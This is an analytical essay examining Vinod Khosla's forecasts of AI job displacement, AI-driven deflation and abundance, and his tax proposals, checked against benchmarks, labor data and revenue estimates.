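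Khosla's most testable forecast of displacement is that it's "pretty unlikely" that a child who is five in 2026 will ever look for a job (Rogelberg, 2026, *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla predicts today's 5-year-olds won't ever need to get*). That child turns 18 in about 2039. So Khosla seems to expect AI to be capable of most work by around 2030, and most people to stop needing jobs about a decade later.

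### Interns first, then AI alone

In the 2024 essay, Khosla predicted that knowledge workers would begin by supervising four or five AI "interns" each, which would at first double their output. He expected this to be the main arrangement for the next decade, with productivity rising two to five times and people still checking most critical work. AI would then take over whole jobs, probably also within the decade.

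Many jobs could disappear even at the intern stage, when a human still signs off on everything. If each worker produced five times as much and demand stayed the same, 80% of workers could lose their jobs.

He expects robots to do the same for manual work, "maybe 5-10 years behind AI software". If software reaches the 80/80 level in 2030, robots follow between 2035 and 2040. That is soon enough for a deadline of 2049, but a deadline of 2030 works only if almost all of the 80% are jobs that people do at a desk or by talking. Far too many people work with their hands for that to be plausible, and the 2024 list of jobs that AI could do includes farm and assembly line workers.

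Khosla has also moved up his robot forecast. In 2024 he imagined a million two-legged robots in ten years and a billion in 25. Rogelberg reports that by March 2026 Khosla expected the billion within the next decade.

Khosla writes that just because AI can do a job doesn't mean that "all societies will allow it", and that each country will decide for itself. He told Fortune that Germany doesn't let robots work in shops on Sundays. He also thinks that people may prefer things made by humans, and that adoption could be "substantially slower" than the technology allows. These caveats make the 2024 forecast much more careful than its later versions.

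### How much paid work AI can do

Two tests measure AI on work that people usually get paid for. The first, OpenAI's GDPval, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals compare a model's work with that of an experienced human. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) gives GPT-5.2 a score of 70.9%, which means its work was as good as the human's or better in about seven of ten comparisons. That was in December 2025, and OpenAI and its competitors have released several newer models since.

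The Remote Labor Index is much harder. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and game development, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The projects represent more than 6,000 hours of work, or about 25 hours each, and an AI agent has to complete each one by itself. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators then compare the result with what a paid professional delivered, and the "automation rate" is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good.

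The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, or about 39 of the 240 projects, according to The Decoder. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. These scores are probably out of date, since Artificial Analysis (2026) was already testing GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on GDPval tasks in September.

Neither test matches Khosla's claim. GDPval is too easy because it gives the model a clear assignment, and working out what the assignment should be is a large part of many jobs. The Remote Labor Index is too strict because an agent that does four-fifths of a project well and ruins the rest gets no credit, while Khosla claims only that AI can do four-fifths of the work. The share of digital work that AI can do in 2026 is probably somewhere between the two scores, and neither test covers manual work.

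In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on both tests to go along with real usefulness. But they warn that even high scores wouldn't mean AI could take over whole digital professions, because the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained. An accountant also has to do work that is less so, such as chasing a client for missing receipts and remembering why last year's books looked odd.

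Still, the trend favors Khosla. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in nine months, doubling about every three and a half months. At that pace it would pass 80% in the spring of 2027, though it probably won't rise that fast, since the remaining projects are likely to be harder and no score can keep doubling as it nears 100%. But Khosla's date is 2030, and it would be rash to rule out his claim for computer-based work by then.

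### Jobs lost so far

Displacement has been much smaller. Rogelberg describes a survey of thousands of senior executives, published in early 2026, in which 90% reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity over the past three years. They expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% through 2029. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote around the same time that AI was "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data".

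Some companies have since attributed large job cuts to AI. Jack Dorsey cited AI when he cut 40% of the staff of the payments company Block in February 2026. *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*, from the Center for AI Safety, cites the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which counted more than 100,000 job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026. American employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month, so these cuts equal about 1% of the total for a typical six months.

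The count could be too high or too low. A company that hired too many people may attribute its layoffs to AI because that sounds better to investors. Another may stop hiring because of AI without laying anyone off, which the count would miss.

Slower hiring would hurt young people first, and there is some evidence that it has. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used US payroll records to study jobs that AI can partly do, such as software development and customer service. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed jobs fell by 13% relative to less exposed ones, while employment among older workers in the same jobs held up. This fits Khosla's picture of AI interns fairly well, because he gives them work that human juniors used to do. But companies had other reasons to hire fewer juniors in those years, including higher interest rates and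 overhiring during the pandemic, and the researchers could only partly rule these out.

In December 2026, Wilkins (2026) wrote in *Chinese Boss Says AI Will Replace Over 40 Percent of All Jobs* that the US labor market showed signs of weakness but no mass job loss. Khosla put the chaotic period between 2030 and 2040, so this doesn't refute his forecast of displacement, but it does mean that the forecast rests almost entirely on reasoning about the future.

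### How fast could it happen?

The main argument for a slow change is that organizations adapt more slowly than technology improves. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Factories took decades to benefit much from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around electric motors instead of just replacing the steam engine. On this view, hospitals, banks and governments will have to redesign their work around AI in a similar way, and better models won't speed that up much.

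Khosla's own comparison with farming also shows how unusual his forecast is. Agriculture employed more than 40% of American workers in 1900 and 4% in 1970, a fall of about half a percentage point a year. If machines took over 64% of all work, the change would be about five times as fast over 25 years, or about twelve times as fast over ten. Khosla accepts that nothing like this has happened before, and expects it to be "very messy".

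The best argument for a fast change is that new organizations can replace old ones without waiting for them to adapt. Khosla told Altman that big companies would die faster than ever in the 2030s, and that "somebody new will reinvent" what they do. A startup that begins with AI has no departments to reorganize and no staff to lay off. AI also runs on computers and networks that offices already have, whereas electric motors needed new wiring and often new buildings.

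Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, has also become more confident that the change will be large. Ganglani (2026), in *Kai-Fu Lee now thinks AI will take far more than 40%*, reports that on December 2 Lee called his earlier forecast of 40% of jobs "very conservative", because language models and agents had improved faster than he predicted. That improvement is a reason to expect more capable AI, but it is weak evidence of how quickly employers will use it. Like Khosla, Lee has money in AI.

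Startups should have the best chance of replacing existing companies where anyone can enter the market and customers can easily switch, as in software, marketing or translation. A startup can't simply open a court or a public school, and it needs permission to run a hospital or a bank. Many of the jobs on Khosla's lists, including psychiatrist and structural engineer, require a license, so new companies would face the same rules as existing ones.

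## Abundance and how Khosla would share it, 2014 to 2026

Khosla expects people to live well without most of today's jobs, because the machines that take over the work should also make almost everything cheap. He explained how in *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?*, the essay Khosla Ventures published in September 2024 and later revised. AI would make expertise nearly free, including that of oncologists and structural engineers. Robots would make manual labor cheap, and AI would help people find more lithium, cobalt and copper. Prices would fall as costs dropped and more companies could offer the same expertise.

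Economists usually fear deflation, a general fall in prices, because companies that earn less tend to invest less and cut staff. Khosla thinks AI would bring falling prices and rising consumption together, provided governments adopt something like universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone with no requirement to work.

He put this utopia perhaps 25 years ahead, around 2049. For 2034 to 2044, he imagined a three-day working week in which people do "the 20% of work we may need or want". The numbers don't match, since 20% of a five-day week is one day. Having less work to do also would not by itself shorten the week, because employers can dismiss people instead of cutting everyone's hours. Dismissing people is often cheaper, since each employee costs money to train and insure. Khosla expects that people will eventually work only if they want to, and that schools will let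 six-year-olds explore their interests instead of preparing them for a job.

### Cheap doctors and a million dollars a head

Khosla illustrates falling prices with doctors' pay. About a million US doctors together earn roughly $350 billion a year. If AI made their expertise 90% cheaper, the same care would cost $35 billion. Khosla doubts that patients would use ten times as much care in every specialty, since cheaper orthopedic care wouldn't cause people to break more legs.

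If use only doubled, patients would get twice the care for $70 billion, but GDP, the market value of everything a country produces, would fall by $280 billion. This is why Khosla considers GDP a poor measure of welfare. "Real" GDP partly solves the problem, because it corrects for price changes and would count the extra care as growth. But the correction works badly when something becomes free, like the map on a phone, so his criticism still has merit.

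The example also shows that cheap expertise alone would save little. Americans spend more than $5 trillion a year on health care, so cutting doctors' pay by 90% would reduce the bill by about 6%. In March 2026 Khosla predicted that all care except procedures like heart surgery would be "near free". Nursing, drugs, hospitals and equipment would also have to become much cheaper for that to happen.

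His other example is GDP per head reaching about $1 million after 50 years of 5% growth. That would multiply US GDP per head by 11.5, from a little under $90,000 today. At 2% growth, it would reach only about $240,000. Khosla gives little reason for assuming 5%. US output per head has grown by about 2% a year since the late 19th century, even with the arrival of electricity, cars and computers. AI that does the work of scientists and engineers might break that pattern, but no country with the world's leading technology has ever grown at 5% a year for 50 years.

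A high average could also leave most people poor. Khosla recognizes this, and writes that the median income should rise along with the average.

### What $10,000 could buy in 2040

Khosla made a bolder claim in his March 2026 interview with Fortune. Lichtenberg reports that Khosla expects $10,000 to buy more by 2040 than a $100,000 income buys now, including a house, education, food and health care. For that to happen, prices would have to fall by 90% in 14 years, or about 15% a year. In the worst four years of the Great Depression, US consumer prices fell by about a quarter in total.

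Housing is the hardest part. Shelter takes about a fifth of American household spending, so a household that spends $100,000 a year needs around $20,000 for it. That alone is twice Khosla's whole budget. Robots could build houses cheaply, but they can't make more land where people want to live. In his 2014 essay, Khosla wrote that technology workers were crowding others out of San Francisco's housing, and suggested that such local problems "may need temporary solutions". Ten years later he named steel, cement and copper, but not land, as perhaps the only real constraints.

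People who don't need jobs don't need to live near them, and cheap self-driving transport would make distant land more useful, so rents in San Francisco might fall a lot. But some places would stay desirable for their beaches, schools or neighbors, and the people who own AI companies would have even more money to bid for them.

Old debts would also get harder to pay. A fixed mortgage payment of $2,000 a month would still come to $24,000 a year, even if other prices fell. Central banks would probably try to prevent such deflation by creating money. Khosla doubts that this would work as well as it used to, but if it did, prices would hold steady and people would need higher incomes instead. His claim is therefore most fairly read as being about what people could afford rather than how many dollars they would have.

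### Customers without wages

People who lose their wages can't buy the cheap goods unless someone gives them money. Citrini Research, which publishes a finance newsletter, made this objection in a widely read thought experiment in February 2026. It warned of a deflationary spiral, since "machines spend zero dollars on discretionary goods". The problem looks large by Khosla's own figures, as he told Fortune that labor accounts for $15 trillion of US GDP and that this "will mostly go away".

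If the economy still produces as much as before, it still generates as much income, but more of it goes to the people who own the machines, the companies and the land. They may spend it on data centers, shares or yachts, so total spending could hold up while displaced workers buy very little. The objection therefore works better as a warning about who gets the goods than as a forecast of collapse. Khosla doesn't really dispute that warning, because his optimistic account of deflation already assumes a basic income.

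### The case against slowing AI

Khosla opposes slowing AI to protect jobs or to reduce its dangers. In the 2024 essay he cites a finding, published in The Lancet twenty years earlier, that better primary care could prevent six million child deaths a year in 42 countries. He argues that AI could make such care nearly free, and asks whether we should worry about a "remote possibility" that AI kills six million people or about the certainty of six million children dying every year.

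The figure is out of date. Deaths of children under five have roughly halved since the early 2000s, to a little under five million a year from all causes. Vaccines, mosquito nets and better basic care achieved much of that decline without AI. Many of the children who still die need a drug, clean water or a clinic within reach, which advice alone won't provide.

A deeper problem is that the comparison understates the danger that most worries AI's critics, human extinction, which would kill about eight billion people rather than six million. A delay would lose only the lives that AI would have saved in the meantime. Suppose AI doctors could save a million children a year. A one-year delay would lose a million lives, but it would save more in expectation if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about one in 8,000. Nobody knows whether it would. Governments could also slow work on more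 powerful models and still let clinics use existing ones, as the Kenyan clinics did with GPT-4o.

Khosla argues more convincingly that if the United States slows down and China doesn't, the world could get the same dangerous technology from a government he trusts much less. He thinks treaties are pointless because nobody can verify how others use AI. This is a serious objection to the United States slowing down alone, but it is less convincing against an agreement to limit the largest training runs, which need huge data centers that are much easier to find than software. Khosla also takes the danger of uncontrolled AI seriously, and wants more safety research and, after testing, mandatory off switches.

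### From "last resort" to a tax plan

In 2014 Khosla thought that redistributing income would probably be necessary but "should be the last resort". He preferred to change the rules that favor capital over labor, such as tax breaks for buying equipment. By 2024 he was writing that universal basic income "could become crucial" and might be "the best equalizer". He still advised small policy changes over the next decade, because nobody could predict the timing of the technology.

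In February 2026 he made a much more specific proposal, in posts on X that TechSpot reproduced. He proposed taking the bottom 125 million taxpayers off the tax rolls and making up the money by taxing capital gains at the same rates as ordinary income, with "a few other tweaks". Capital gains are profits from selling assets such as shares, and the United States taxes them at lower rates than wages if the seller held the asset for more than a year. In March he told Fortune that nobody should pay federal income tax below $100,000 a year, starting in 2030.

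Governments tax capital lightly to encourage investment and growth. Khosla forecasts abundance, so he asks why they should keep doing so "in a world where growth isn't in short supply" (Lichtenberg 2026, *Silicon Valley legend Vinod Khosla has 'no plans to leave California'*). He also fears that voters will "revoke capitalism" if it leaves 80% of them behind.

Khosla's March proposal does little for the people he is most worried about. Someone who has lost a job has no wages to tax, so an income tax exemption is worth nothing to them. Low earners often pay more in payroll taxes, which fund Social Security and Medicare, than in income tax, and the proposal covers only income tax.

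Khosla goes further in his June 2026 Financial Times op-ed. He would still tax capital gains like wages, which he expects to raise $400 billion a year, and pay rebates to people who earn less than $75,000. He would also put a 20% tax on robot labor and on the processing power that AI runs on. The government would provide basic services almost free, and a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund like Norway's) would give citizens a share of the gains.

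### What the taxes would raise

Khosla says his March proposal would be revenue neutral, meaning the government would collect as much as before. Gioino (2026), in *Vinod Khosla thinks future presidential candidates should run on removing income tax*, puts the income tax paid by households below $100,000 at no more than $1 trillion to $1.4 trillion a year. The figure is much lower in IRS data for 2022, when filers with incomes below about $100,000 paid roughly 13% of the $2.1 trillion total, or some $270 billion. Filers below about $50,000 paid 3%, or around $60 billion, so the tax lost by exempting incomes below $75,000, Khosla's later threshold, lies between those two amounts. Many of the people he wants to exempt already pay no federal income tax.

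These figures are for an exemption limited to people earning up to $100,000. A single person just over that limit would owe about $13,000, and would be better off earning a little less. Congress could avoid this by exempting the first $100,000 of everyone's income, but that would cost far more, because richer people would benefit too.

Raising $400 billion from capital gains is much harder. The top federal rate is 20% on long-term gains and 37% on wages, so taxing gains at the wage rate would add 17 percentage points for the investors with the highest incomes. Even if nobody changed their behavior, raising $400 billion this way would take about $2.4 trillion of gains a year. Americans realized about $2 trillion of gains in 2021, a record at the time.

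People would put off selling, because they owe the tax only when they sell. An investor with a $1 million gain on some shares would owe $370,000 instead of $200,000. If she keeps the shares until she dies, the law resets their purchase price to their value on that day, and her heirs owe nothing on the gain. Until then she can borrow against the shares to pay her bills. Gioino cites a study that found US households gained about $116 trillion between 1954 and 2021 but reported less than a fifth of it on their tax returns.

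Official and academic estimates are therefore far below Khosla's. In 2021 the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated that raising the top rate on capital gains to 39.6% would reduce federal revenue by $33 billion over ten years, because investors would sell so much less. If Congress also stopped resetting the purchase price at death, the plan would raise $113 billion. The Treasury expected a similar package to raise about $320 billion over ten years, or about $32 billion a year. Khosla's version would reach more taxpayers, and share prices have risen a lot since 2021, but neither is likely to increase $32 billion a year to $400 billion.

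Khosla notes that people who make more than $10 million a year pay 40% of capital gains tax. That makes his proposal fairer, but it doesn't mean the proposal would raise more money, because those people have the best advisers and the least need to sell. One of his February "tweaks" was to end tax-free borrowing against assets, and changes like that could matter more than the tax rate.

Revenue from the levy on AI is harder to estimate. At 20%, it would bring in $200 billion for every $1 trillion of compute and robot labor. It would make AI more expensive, which works against the low prices Khosla is counting on, and it would tax a program that helps a nurse at the same rate as one that replaces a clerk. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists similar ideas, including a robot tax on employers and a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. *A new bill would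 tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a proposal to spend revenue from a token tax on work in construction, child care and elder care if AI causes mass unemployment. That would give people wages, whereas Khosla mostly offers them cash and services.

### The plan against his own forecast

Even if the taxes raised everything Khosla expects, the money might not go far. The United States has about 163 million workers, so if 64% of them lost their jobs, about 104 million people would need support. This overstates his 80/80 claim by treating a claim about capability as a forecast of job losses, but his op-ed does assume mass underemployment. The table divides his $400 billion, and the $1 trillion he hopes for, among those workers.

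| Money each year | Per displaced worker | Worth in today's goods if prices fell by 90% |
|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | about $3,800 | about $38,000 |
| $1 trillion | about $9,600 | about $96,000 |

At today's prices, both amounts are well below the official poverty line of about $16,000 for one person. If prices fell as far as Khosla expects, the larger amount would buy more than an average worker's pay buys now. Whether the plan would be generous or far too small depends on his price forecast, which looks very doubtful for housing.

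The last column is also too favorable to him, because it holds tax revenue constant while prices collapse. A company that sells its products for a tenth of the old price may earn much less in dollars, and its shares may be worth less. Investors with losses pay no capital gains tax. To keep collecting $400 billion, the government would need share prices to stay high while almost everything else became cheap.

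A sovereign wealth fund could help, but not quickly. At a payout rate of 4% a year, it would need $25 trillion to distribute $1 trillion annually. Norway built its fund over decades from oil money it didn't need to spend. The United States already borrows heavily every year, so to build one it would have to borrow more, raise taxes or take shares in AI companies.

### Whether politics permits it

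OpenAI published similar ideas in April 2026 in a 13-page paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. It recommended higher taxes on capital gains "at the top", taxes related to automated labor, and a public wealth fund that would pay returns to citizens. According to The Decoder, the paper left open how to finance the fund. Since Khosla owns part of OpenAI, the paper adds little independent support for his plan. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment called it "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism", as quoted in Lichtenberg's *Sam Altman and Vinod Khosla agree* (2026).

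OpenAI proposed benefits that expand automatically when job losses from AI pass a set level. A trigger like that would improve Khosla's plan, because his exemption would start in 2030 whether or not many people had lost their jobs. Bunn and Muresiano (2026), in *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong*, object to the whole approach and write that the tax code "doesn't need an apocalypse clause". Job losses so far give them a reasonable case against large changes now, but a trigger would cost little if the losses never came.

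Khosla sees politics as the main uncertainty. When Elon Musk predicted in July 2026 that money won't matter by 2036, Khosla replied that this would be true "only if the politics permits this great abundance" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*). He had said much the same in 2024, so the condition isn't a late excuse. But it makes the forecast hard to test, because he could blame politicians if abundance never arrives.

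He has also fought California's Proposition 40, which would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion. Its supporters hoped to raise $100 billion, mainly for health care. Khosla said the state would drive away its best taxpayers for a single payment, and compared this to a junkie's "one-time shot". The California Budget & Policy Center also saw a risk to future revenue. The measure covered anyone who lived in the state at the start of 2026, so billionaires who moved later might still have owed the tax, but California would have lost their income taxes in later years.

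His preference for a federal tax is consistent with this argument, since the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live. It would also suit him better, because a billionaire can put off a capital gains tax for life but has to pay a wealth tax even if he sells nothing.

Voters rejected Proposition 40 in November 2026. Opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one, according to LAist's *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax* (2026), and the union behind the measure plans to try again in 2028. Khosla had warned that billionaires would leave even if the tax failed, because "there will be another one".
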